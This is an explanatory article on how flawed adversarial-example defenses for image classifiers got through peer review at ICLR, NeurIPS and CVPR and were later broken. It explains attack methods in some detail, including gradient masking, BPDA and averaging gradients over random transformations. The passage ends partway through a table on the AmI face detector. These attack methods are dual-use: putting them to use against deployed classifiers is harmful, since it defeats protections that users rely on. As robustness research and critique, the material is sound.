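# How flawed adversarial defense papers pass peer review and are corrected afterwards

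## How defenses are tested and how papers about them are reviewed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. It looks the same to a person after the change, but an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it. A defense is a method meant to keep the model correct on such inputs or to detect them. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and selective conferences have accepted a good number of them after peer review. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), nine researchers who had built or attacked defenses, observed in their guidelines *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defense soon turn out to be incorrect.

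How flawed defense papers got through review depends partly on what testing a defense can show, and partly on who reviews the paper and how much of their reviews becomes public.

### Threat models and perturbation bounds

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal (causing any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), what the attacker knows about the system, and what changes the attacker may make.

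For images, authors usually limit the changes with a perturbation bound, ε. The most common version, the ℓ∞ bound, lets no pixel value change by more than ε. A typical ε is 8/255, which means that on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), each value may change by at most 8, or about 3 percent of the range. Another common version, the ℓ2 bound, limits the overall distance between the original and altered images. Real attackers need not respect either limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They still defend using it because it is precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

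The convention about what attackers know comes from cryptography. Designers assume that the attacker knows the whole method, and they keep secret only small, replaceable items such as a key. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and the defense in full. Nearly all the defenses discussed here were claimed to withstand such attacks. A defense may still draw fresh random numbers each time it runs, provided the attacker knows how it draws them.

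Attackers must also keep to the threat model. If authors claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of size 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as breaking the defense.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Ordinary accuracy is easy to measure by running the model on test images and counting the correct labels. Measuring robustness takes only a small change to the code, as Nicholas Carlini showed in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, a talk he gave while at Google. The evaluator replaces the test images `x_test` with `A(x_test, model)`, where `A` is an attack. But the evaluator has to choose `A`, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is.

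Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after every attack the evaluator has tried. For images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, a model $f$ and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an image counts as a failure if any attack on it succeeds. Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly. One attack succeeds on 40 of them and another on 30, with 15 images in common. The model fails on 55 images, so its robust accuracy is 45 percent, compared with 60 percent under the stronger attack alone. Adding a third attack can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged.

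A defense's security depends on how well it performs against the worst change the threat model allows, which researchers usually can't compute for a network of realistic size. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true one. Some methods do prove a lower limit, but as of 2019 the robustness they could certify was far smaller than what the best unproven defenses appeared to have. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure, while an attacker who searches for it may well find it.

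Defenders have a harder task than attackers because they have to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. When authors report that five known attacks failed, readers can't tell from the number in the results table whether the defense is strong or the attacks were wrong for it.

### PGD, and a rounding step that stops it

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the gradient, which shows how the model's error (its "loss") would change if each pixel value rose a little. PGD starts at or near the original image, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any value that has gone beyond the bound, and repeats:

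$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right)\right).$$

Here α is the step size, $L$ is the loss for the true label $y$, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the pulling back.

PGD owes much of its standing to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In that paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that it ended at nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, a defense in which the model learns from adversarial examples made during training. Their model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, kept 46 percent accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation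 Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for defenses.

But the restart experiments used ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so their results may not hold for a model whose designer has added a part that spoils the gradient. A toy case with a single pixel shows the problem.

Suppose a pixel value x lies between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels it "bright" when x is above 0.45 and "dark" otherwise. The defense rounds x to the nearest tenth before classification. The pixel starts at 0.52, its true label is "bright", an attack can change x by at most 0.1, and the loss is 0.45 minus the rounded value. Since 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 all round to 0.5, a tiny change to x doesn't change the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD never moves from its starting point. An evaluator who ran only this attack would report a robust accuracy of 100 percent.

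The attacker can get around this by applying the rounding when checking the classifier's answer, but computing the gradient as if rounding did nothing. This approximation is nearly correct because the rounded value is always close to x. The gradient of the loss becomes −1, and with a step size of 0.03 the attack goes as follows.

| Step | x under plain PGD | x with the stand-in gradient | Rounded value with the stand-in | Label with the stand-in |
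|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.5 | bright |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.5 | bright |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.5 | bright |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.4 | dark |

After three steps the pixel has moved by 0.09, inside the bound, and the label is wrong. The rounding had in fact protected nothing. Apart from a tie at exactly 0.45, the classifier gives the same answer with it as without it, for every possible x. (A random starting point would have landed on a "dark" value about 15 percent of the time in this example. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values instead of one, and there an evaluator cannot count on luck.)

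Researchers call this gradient masking: the defense makes the gradient useless to an attack, but the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defense makes masking inevitable, and named the stand-in technique backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The stand-in can be any smooth function close to the troublesome step. They found that it should replace that step only when computing the gradient. Using it in the forward pass as well made the attack useless or many times weaker, because the attack then targeted a different model.

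Real defenses of this kind are more elaborate than rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.13 became 1100000000 and 0.66 became 1111110000. Randomness can also mask gradients, because a gradient computed for one random draw may mislead the attacker about the next. Athalye and colleagues handled this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Very deep computations can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it extremely large, even if the designer didn't intend it.

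### Adaptive attacks

BPDA on a rounding step is a simple adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defense under test. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any defense paper because researchers tuned existing attacks, including their default settings, against earlier defenses. A new defense may defeat those settings by accident.

Asking authors for adaptive attacks was not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defenses tested this way had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Using existing techniques, they attacked thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, almost all with some adaptive evaluation, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. The original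 evaluations had often reused an adaptive attack designed for a different defense. Some attacks also maximized a quantity that did not reliably indicate success, so even a perfect search would have ended at an input the model still labelled correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they tested, but they picked each one to illustrate a different idea, so the result is not a failure rate for the field. However, they fixed the list before they knew the results. They also wrote to every defense's authors, and all but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

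A paper can contain a section headed "adaptive attacks", written in good faith, and still be wrong in a way that reviewers can't see until somebody builds a better attack. That takes time; according to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses it studied as attacking them. Published checklists and automatic tests can catch some weak evaluations, but passing them does not show that a defense works.

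### What each venue makes public

Much of this research appears at large annual conferences, which are as important in machine learning as journals are in other fields. Several reviewers read each submission, the authors reply, and an area chair weighs the discussion and recommends a decision. Outsiders can later inspect some of this process, but how much varies widely.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has the most open review process. It uses OpenReview, a website where each paper has its own page. Under ICLR's 2027 guidelines, everyone can read the reviews once the conference releases them with the reviewers' names removed. Authors reply on the same page and may revise the paper. Anyone with an account can post a public comment. Outsiders must sign theirs, though some comments on older papers are anonymous. The reviewers and area chair then confer in private.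 Rejected papers stay on the site with their reviews, as do papers withdrawn after the deadline.

NeurIPS, the other conference that matters most here, makes less of its reviewing public. According to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, the conference publishes the reviews, the area chair's summary and the discussion with the authors for accepted papers. For rejected papers, it publishes them only if the authors opt in within two weeks. Outsiders can therefore study how reviewers came to accept a defense that later failed, but they see few cases in which reviewers rejected a flawed one, so they can't work out how often NeurIPS reviewers catch a bad defense.

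Security conferences such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also accept defense papers but do not publish the individual reviews. For these papers, the available evidence is the paper itself and whatever its authors or critics later disclose.

Even a public review page leaves out the private discussion between reviewers and the area chair. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes reviewers who raised their scores just to end a back-and-forth with the authors, then stayed silent or were critical in that discussion. A raised score may therefore mean that the authors answered the objection, or that the reviewer wanted to end the exchange.

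ICLR's review record for 2026 is also incomplete, because the conference reversed every change reviewers had made to their reviews and scores since the discussion began. It did so after a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of anonymous reviewers in November 2025. Someone collected the details of more than ten thousand submissions, one person posted comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers, and third parties harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR also froze public comments and gave every paper a new area chair.

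The machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS do not require reviewers to test anything. ICLR encourages authors to submit code and reviewers to look at it, but requires neither. NeurIPS reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material.

### Carlini's reviewer-shortage argument

On February 20, 2020, as the paper on the thirteen defenses came out, Carlini asked on his website why top conferences kept accepting defenses that did not work (*Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini 2020). He partly blamed a shortage of qualified reviewers. ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) had each received between fifty and a hundred defense papers in their latest rounds. With so many, he argued, a few would reach reviewers who had no experience of evaluating defenses, and some of those papers would get in "just because no one was there to strike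 them down".

Carlini gave no calculation, but simple arithmetic illustrates his argument. The example below assumes 75 submissions, the middle of his range, each with three independently chosen reviewers. The shares of competent reviewers are also assumed, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Share of reviewers competent to judge a defense | Papers with no competent reviewer | Papers with one or none |
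|---|---|---|
| One half | 9.4 | 37.5 |
| Three quarters | 1.2 | 11.7 |
| Nine tenths | 0.1 | 2.1 |

If half the reviewers are competent, the chance that all three of a paper's reviewers are not is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, so about nine of the 75 papers get no competent reader. If three quarters are competent, the chance falls to one in 64, or about one paper. The argument therefore depends heavily on the share of competent reviewers, which nobody knows. A higher share weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a lone expert can still be overruled by two enthusiastic colleagues, and the figures in the right-hand column fall more slowly. Resubmission also helps a weak paper. If half the reviewers are competent, a paper submitted to three conferences in turn has a one-in-three chance of getting a panel with no competent member at least once.

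The assumption of independent assignment is clearly false, though it is hard to say which way it errs overall. Conferences try to match papers to reviewers by topic, which should send defense papers to people who know the subject. But many of those people have built defenses and never broken one, and matching by topic does not distinguish them from people who have.

Carlini blamed reviewers only in part. He thought that proper evaluation is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. He also pointed to incentives, since an author who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result that conferences are unlikely to accept. He faulted reviewers for their preferences as well as their lack of knowledge. In his experience, they rejected papers with modest results under a restricted threat model and favored sweeping claims, which in this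 field are usually wrong. More expert reviewers would help with that only if they also rewarded smaller claims.

### Reviewing load in 2025 and 2026

Conferences have grown a lot since Carlini wrote. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it had 20,518 reviewers. Its chairs acknowledged that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people handle a paper, and that existing reviewers "may not be topically qualified" for newer subjects. They had also cut back on bidding, in which reviewers ask for the papers they want, because some people had abused it to help their friends. They relied more on automated matching instead, which they thought probably added a different kind of noise.

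At ICLR the number of submissions has outrun the number of reviewers. The conference's ICLR (2026) fact sheet gives these figures:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 | +68% |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | +18% |
| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 | +99% |

A retrospective by ICLR (2026) counts 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, or about four per reviewer and about four per paper. In the illustration above, where half the pool is competent, a fourth reviewer lowers the chance of an entirely unqualified panel from one in eight to one in sixteen. Adding a reviewer helps only if the competent share holds steady as the pool grows, and the chairs' own remarks give reason to doubt that it does.

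Willing reviewers are hard to find even for smaller jobs. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from past lists of top reviewers, to judge proposals for its 2026 workshops, and recruited 353.

Reviewers appear to face even more papers for ICLR 2027. In an October 2026 social media post, the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) put submissions at 60,000 and included a screenshot of another researcher's claim that this exceeded all earlier years combined. If that figure is right, four reviews per paper would mean roughly 240,000 reviews. ICLR had expected growth and had already limited each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author's team includes nobody qualified to review. ICLR's chairs explained that about 20 percent of the 2026 submissions had no author on the program committee, and that they expected a much higher share for 2027.

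For most submissions, at least one author must now serve as a reviewer. An author qualifies with one accepted paper at any of about two dozen conferences and journals, including several in robotics and language processing, and that paper doesn't have to involve adversarial attacks.

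## The seven ICLR 2018 defenses broken before the conference

In late January 2018, ICLR announced which papers it had accepted. Three days later Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, posted a webpage saying he had broken seven of the new defenses, according to a Wired article carried by Zeus News. He and his collaborators, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, posted the first version of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* on February 1. Peer review had already finished, and the conference was about three months away. The three later won a best paper award at ICML for the attacks.

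### Which papers the attacks covered

In the slides for their ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at ICLR 2018, while the Wired article counted 11. They studied the nine that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof, which they called "non-certified" defenses. Their paper lists three exclusions: two defenses with proofs, and one that claimed to resist only black-box attackers, who cannot see inside the model. Neither the paper nor the slides identifies the remaining defense.

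Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Working within each paper's threat model as they understood it, Athalye and colleagues reported completely breaking six of the seven, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent, and partially breaking the other, Defense-GAN.

They could not refute the claims for the other two. Mądry's adversarial training kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031, or about 8/255. A variant called cascade adversarial training kept 15 percent at about half that bound, where Mądry's method kept over 70 percent. The cascade paper had claimed only 16 percent because it tested the defense with a strong attack, and ICLR accepted it despite the low figure.

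All nine were accepted papers, so the study can't show how many flawed defenses the same reviewers turned away.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, a paper from Google, started from a theory about why adversarial examples exist. On this theory, neural networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way, so many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large effect. The authors tried to break the linearity by no longer giving the network the pixel value itself. With $l$ levels, a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 becomes a row of $l$ digits:

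$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 becomes 1111110000. The gradient is therefore zero, as with rounding, and PGD fails.

Buckman and colleagues recognized that ordinary gradient descent could not attack such a model, so they built their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), to search over the discrete codes. A reviewer checking for an attack designed against the defense would therefore have found one. Buckman and colleagues also used LS-PGA for adversarial training, and claimed that combining this training with their defense raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00 to 79.16 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20 to 94.30 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

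Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, with a ramp as the stand-in for each digit:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k=\min\left(\max\left(x-k/l,\,0\right),\,1\right).$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.68 and the attacker may change it by 0.031. The ramps for the first six digits rise as $x$ rises, while the last four are flat at zero. The gradient for the pixel is therefore the sum of the loss's gradients with respect to the six digits that are 1. If the sum is positive, the attack raises the pixel. Three steps of 0.01 take it to 0.71, which changes the code from 1111110000 to 1111111000.

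The sum is only a hint about what the seventh digit will do, since that digit's own ramp is flat until $x$ passes 0.7. Individual steps can be wrong for this reason, and Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more of them than an ordinary attack. The hints were still good enough to break the defense:

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Bound ε | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
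| Thermometer encoding alone | 0.015 | not given | 1% |
| Thermometer encoding alone | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |

(The attack paper's formula contains a slip. Athalye and colleagues wrote that rounding the ramp down gives back the original code. For a pixel of 0.68 the first ramp has the value 0.58, which rounds down to 0 when the digit should be 1. Rounding up gives the right code. The attack itself uses only the ramp's slope, so the slip does no harm.)

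Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the adversarially trained model's 80 percent accuracy with the defenders' own attack, which is some evidence that they had rebuilt the defense properly. BPDA then reduced its accuracy to 30 percent, well below the 47 percent that adversarial training achieves without the encoding, so the encoding had made a working defense worse. Their explanation is that the model had trained against LS-PGA and learned to resist only that weaker attack.

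In the defenders' own experiments, a black-box attack did more damage than a white-box attack, which was a warning sign. Adversarial examples made on a different, adversarially trained model cut the thermometer model's accuracy to 67 percent, while the white-box attack left it at 80 percent. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so white-box results should never look better for the defense. If both tests used the same bound, the paper's own data put robust accuracy at 67 percent or lower. A 2017 paper had already linked this pattern to gradient masking, so a reviewer who knew the literature could have objected without inventing an attack.

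### The other six defenses

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and a harder test than CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues described the claims and results for the other six defenses as follows.

| Defense | Method and claim | Accuracy after the attack | Why the original tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | Damages and repairs the image, or rebuilds it from patches of clean images; over 60% accuracy on ImageNet | 0% | The repair steps have no useful gradient, and some are random |
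| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Detects adversarial examples from an input's distances to its neighbors; claims to be hard to evade | 5% on CIFAR-10 | The detector misses adversarial examples that the classifier labels with high confidence |
| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | Switches off random parts of the network; claims robustness on CIFAR-10 | 0%, from a faulty test | The authors took one gradient step, using one random draw |
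| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random; 32.8% on ImageNet under the authors' strongest attack | 0% | The authors' attack overfitted to a few fixed patterns |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward more probable images; 46% on CIFAR-10 | 9% | The authors did not attack through the cleaning step |
| Defense-GAN | Redraws the image with a generative model; claims robustness on MNIST | 55% | Adversarial examples exist among the images the generator can draw |

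Random resizing shows how authors could consider an attack and wrongly dismiss it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width $r$ between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at random on a blank square 331 pixels wide. An image of width $r$ fits in $(332-r)^2$ positions, so the number of possible patterns is

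$$33^2+32^2+\dots+2^2=12{,}528.$$

They tested an attack on a small, fixed set of patterns, but thought that attacking a much larger set would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge. Athalye and colleagues did not need to try every pattern. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right]=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right].$$

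They could therefore draw a few new patterns $t$ at random at each step and average the gradients, so that the altered image would not depend on any particular pattern. They counted an image as broken only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to zero.

Xie and colleagues had also come second in a defense contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, with an entry that combined resizing and adversarial training. Such contests rank defenses only against the attacks that entrants submit, which may not include one designed for a particular defense. The ranking was therefore weaker independent evidence than a reviewer might reasonably have thought.

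In *PixelDefend*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2017) used a generative model, which learns what ordinary images look like, to clean up suspicious images before classification. They argued that an attacker could not usefully compute gradients through the cleaning, because the cleaning was slow and the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues got around this with BPDA. They tested a close variant of PixelDefend, using a related generative model for which a trained copy was available.

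Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image it can find among those its generator can produce. The attackers found adversarial examples among those images. A perfect search would have left these examples unchanged, and the defense's accuracy would have been zero, but the actual search was imperfect and often altered them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45 percent of images. The defense's principle had failed, and the protection that remained came from errors in its search.

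The detector, LID, was the only one of the seven defenses that ICLR had chosen for a talk instead of a poster, and it took the least effort to evade. Athalye and colleagues evaded it by attacking the classifier as if the detector did not exist, generating adversarial examples that the classifier labeled with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner had published this kind of attack in 2017.

Reviewers could not have asked for BPDA by name, because the February paper introduced it, but other techniques were older. In 2017, Athalye and three others had described averaging over random changes. Treating a troublesome step as if it did nothing had been a known way to train networks since 2013. A reviewer with experience of attacks could have asked for either technique, although the authors would still have had to carry out the attack well.

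In their slides, Athalye and colleagues credited the defense papers with a "serious effort to evaluate" and estimated that most spent about half their space on evaluation. A long evaluation therefore did not show that a defense had been tested against the right attack.

### The faulty test of stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed randomly dropping some of the network's internal values, mostly the smaller ones, each time it runs. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws and reported that accuracy fell to 9 percent at a perturbation bound of 0.015 and to 0 percent at 0.031.

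In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported that the attackers' re-implementation of Stochastic Activation Pruning had artificially weakened the defense, and that the 2018 attack did not work against a correct version. Dhillon and Carlini's new attack, built with BPDA, reduced the defense's accuracy to 0.1 percent. Carlini took sole responsibility for the error.

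The original conclusion was right, but for more than two and a half years the published evidence for it was wrong. During that time, a reader who argued that this particular attack did not show SAP was broken would have been correct. A defender and an attacker worked together to settle the matter, but the paper in the ICML proceedings still gives the 2018 figures.

When Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, only four of the nine defense teams had released complete source code. Their defenses were adversarial training, LID, the input transformations and random resizing. Athalye and colleagues therefore had no complete original code against which to check their reimplementation of SAP. Their ICML slides listed three safeguards: reproducing each original claim under the original weak attack, showing the defenders the results, and publishing the attack code. They also acknowledged that they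 might have made mistakes. None of these steps had revealed the SAP error by the time of the talk.

The attack paper also describes SAP backwards. Athalye and colleagues wrote that the chance of dropping a value is proportional to its size, which would remove the largest values most often. This doesn't prove that the code had the same mistake, but it gave anyone comparing the two papers in 2018 a reason to check.

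### How the attack paper's count changed

Athalye and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first version that they had examined "all defenses accepted to ICLR 2018", that seven of the eight relied on obfuscated gradients, and that they had circumvented all seven. This was too strong, because they had left out the defenses with proofs and the one presented as secure only against black-box attacks, and their attack on Defense-GAN succeeded less than half the time.

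In a revised version, Athalye and colleagues narrowed the scope to "non-certified white-box-secure defenses" and claimed six complete breaks and one partial break. That version's abstract and results table cover nine defenses, but its conclusion still reads "seven of eight accepted defenses". The added defense was probably cascade adversarial training, which the revised version discusses but omits from its references. The final version has seven of nine throughout. The addition lowered the share of defenses with obfuscated gradients from 88 to 78 percent. Six of the nine, or 67 percent, were completely broken.

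Some smaller changes also favored the defenders. The reported accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer model rose from 20 percent in the revised version to 30 percent in the final one. The attackers replaced their claim that Defense-GAN "is not effective" on CIFAR-10 with the fairer statement that its authors did not argue it was secure there. They also added that the LID authors had tried their own adaptive attack. The final paper does not list these changes, so readers have to compare versions to find them.

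Others kept using the first count. RBC Borealis (2018), a Canadian bank's AI research group, reported after attending the conference that "Seven out of 8 defense papers were broken" before it started. The group concluded that methods without theoretical guarantees are less reliable than they seem. That is a fair warning about untested claims, but adversarial training had withstood the same attackers without such a guarantee.

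### Reviews, replies and the published papers

ICLR used OpenReview for these papers, and the attack paper's bibliography links to their threads. Athalye and colleagues did not describe the reviews in their paper or slides, so one would have to read the threads to find out whether any reviewer had asked for a stronger attack, and whether anyone announced or disputed the breaks in public comments. The defense papers show only what a reviewer could have noticed.

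The attackers thanked members of five of the seven teams for discussing their defenses. They named nobody from the SAP or Defense-GAN teams, although they said in their slides that they had shown their results to the papers' authors. In replies printed as footnotes to the attack paper, the LID team stressed that they had not intended their method as a defense, and the input transformations team suggested that theirs might be stronger against an attacker who lacked full information about one of its steps.

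Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the thermometer encoding paper, soon acknowledged the attacks in print. In March 2018, he and his co-authors wrote in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, a paper on another defense, that Athalye's team "broke several defenses proposed for the white box setting".

The abstract of *Thermometer Encoding* did not change. An anonymous workshop version from 2017 has the same headline figures as the published abstract. Buckman and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR, and the conference's page for the poster has the original abstract. As of June 2026, Google's publication page still carried the claim that the encoding "significantly increases the robustness of the network", with no mention of the attack beside the abstract.

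The record for the other papers is more mixed:

- Song and colleagues revised PixelDefend on February 14 and May 21, 2018, both after the break. The dates alone don't show whether they were responding to it. On their conference poster, Song and colleagues still presented the method as a defense.
- Dhillon and colleagues first posted SAP as a preprint on March 5, more than a month after the attack, with an abstract that proposed it as a defense. Since the 2018 attack on SAP was faulty, they had better grounds for doing so than anyone knew at the time.
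- The published abstract on input transformations credits the defenses' strength to their "non-differentiable nature and their inherent randomness". Athalye and colleagues had identified exactly these properties as the reason the original attacks failed.

### Disputes over what the attacker may know

Athalye and colleagues included *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2018) among the defenses that claimed white-box security, although its abstract does not use the term white-box. In the abstract, Guo and colleagues claimed to stop 60 percent of strong "gray-box" attacks and 90 percent of strong black-box attacks. They used "gray-box" to mean that the model's architecture and parameters are public.

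The disagreement is about the random choices the defense makes. One of the transformations, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues considered it "particularly crucial" that an attacker could not see the random choices at test time. The attack by Athalye and colleagues met that condition but required knowing the quilting process. The defense might resist attacks better if the defender could keep that process secret, as Guo and colleagues suggested. But the process is part of the published method, and Athalye and colleagues insisted in their slides that a threat model must assume the attacker has read the paper.

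Another objection was that the attack paper's summary table gives results for each defense alone, although four of the broken defenses (thermometer encoding, the input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend) had been proposed for use with adversarial training as well. This makes some of them look worse than the full proposal. Thermometer encoding's accuracy under attack was 0 percent alone and 30 percent with adversarial training. PixelDefend combined with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training by itself. The main text gives no combined result for the input transformations or random resizing, and the attackers conceded in their slides that they had usually not tested such combinations. They had shown that these two defenses did not work alone, but not how much they might add to adversarial training.

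Xie's argument about computing time also depends on the threat model. Athalye and colleagues rejected artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. They argued that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if both are equally easy to fool. That seems right for a laboratory claim of white-box security. A defender who faces many automated attacks, each using little computation, might still value the delay, but would need to claim that the defense makes attacks require more computation, and these papers did not report that.

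A similar dispute arose months later over two defenses at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced both to 0 percent accuracy on ImageNet with changes of at most 4/255, a tighter limit than the original papers had considered. This time both defense teams had released their code and trained models, so the attackers did not have to rebuild anything.

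Pixel Deflection replaced random pixels with nearby ones and then removed the resulting noise. Athalye and Carlini used BPDA for the replacement step. Their attack made the model give a label they chose for 97 percent of images, counting an image as a success only if it got that label in nine runs out of ten.

High-level Representation Guided Denoiser (HGD) used a neural network to clean each image before classification. It had no random steps, and its gradient was ordinary. Athalye and Carlini ran standard PGD through the denoiser and classifier together and succeeded every time, even when they chose in advance which wrong label the classifier should output. Another team had already found the defense ineffective. A reviewer needed only to ask whether the authors had run PGD on the whole system.

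The HGD paper addressed this objection by noting that its "white-box" attacks were what Carlini and Wagner had called oblivious attacks, in which the attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the defense. Athalye and Carlini replied that Carlini and Wagner had defined this attacker only as an extremely weak case, to show that some defenses failed even then. They added that many earlier defenses already resisted oblivious attacks, and that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place.

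The attack on HGD showed that the defense was not white-box secure in the usual sense. Strictly speaking, it did not refute the authors' measurements, because it went beyond the threat model they had stated. They had disclosed that this model differed from the usual one, but readers who saw only the label "white-box" would have expected much stronger protection. A reviewer could have addressed this by asking for a different label, without running an attack.

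## Attacks Meet Interpretability, a NeurIPS 2018 spotlight paper

In September 2018, seven months after Athalye's team broke the ICLR defenses, NeurIPS accepted *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which presented AmI, a detector for adversarial photographs of faces. The conference chose the paper as a spotlight, an honor given to few submissions. In the published reviews, one reviewer admitted to not being an expert on attacks. Carlini broke the detector in February 2019.

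### How AmI works

AmI protects VGG-Face, a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and names the person. Tao and colleagues supposed that the network recognizes an ordinary photograph by features people can see, such as the eyes and nose, and that an adversarial photograph fools it through features people can't interpret. They looked for neurons (values computed inside the network) that change with the visible features, and called them attribute witnesses. The attributes they used were the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth.

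"Attacks Meet Interpretability" used two tests to find the witnesses for the nose. The first pasted other people's noses into one photograph and kept the neurons whose values changed by more than the median for their layer. The second pasted the original nose into other people's photographs and kept the neurons whose values changed by no more than the median. A neuron had to pass both tests to count as a witness. The paper found ten photographs to be enough, and each attribute had fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer.

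Next they made a second copy of the network, without retraining it, in which the witnesses count for more. A witness with value $v$ becomes

$$v'=1.15\,v+\left(1-e^{-(v-v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\right)v,$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the smallest witness value in the layer, σ is the standard deviation of the witness values, and β is a setting that the authors fixed at 60. A witness three standard deviations above the minimum is multiplied by about 1.20. The copy also shrinks other neurons whose values are above the witnesses' average. One that is three standard deviations above it loses about 3 percent. These changes are small, but they accumulate from layer to layer.

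Both networks then name the person in the photograph. If they disagree, AmI rejects the photograph as adversarial.

### Claimed detection rates

Tao and colleagues made 100 adversarial photographs with each of seven attacks and compared AmI with an earlier detector called feature squeezing. The table gives a range where they tried two choices of the wrong label.

| Attack | What it changes | Caught by AmI | Caught by feature squeezing |
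|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | One area of the image | 97–98% | 71–77% |
| Glasses | A glasses-shaped area | 85% | 58–73% |
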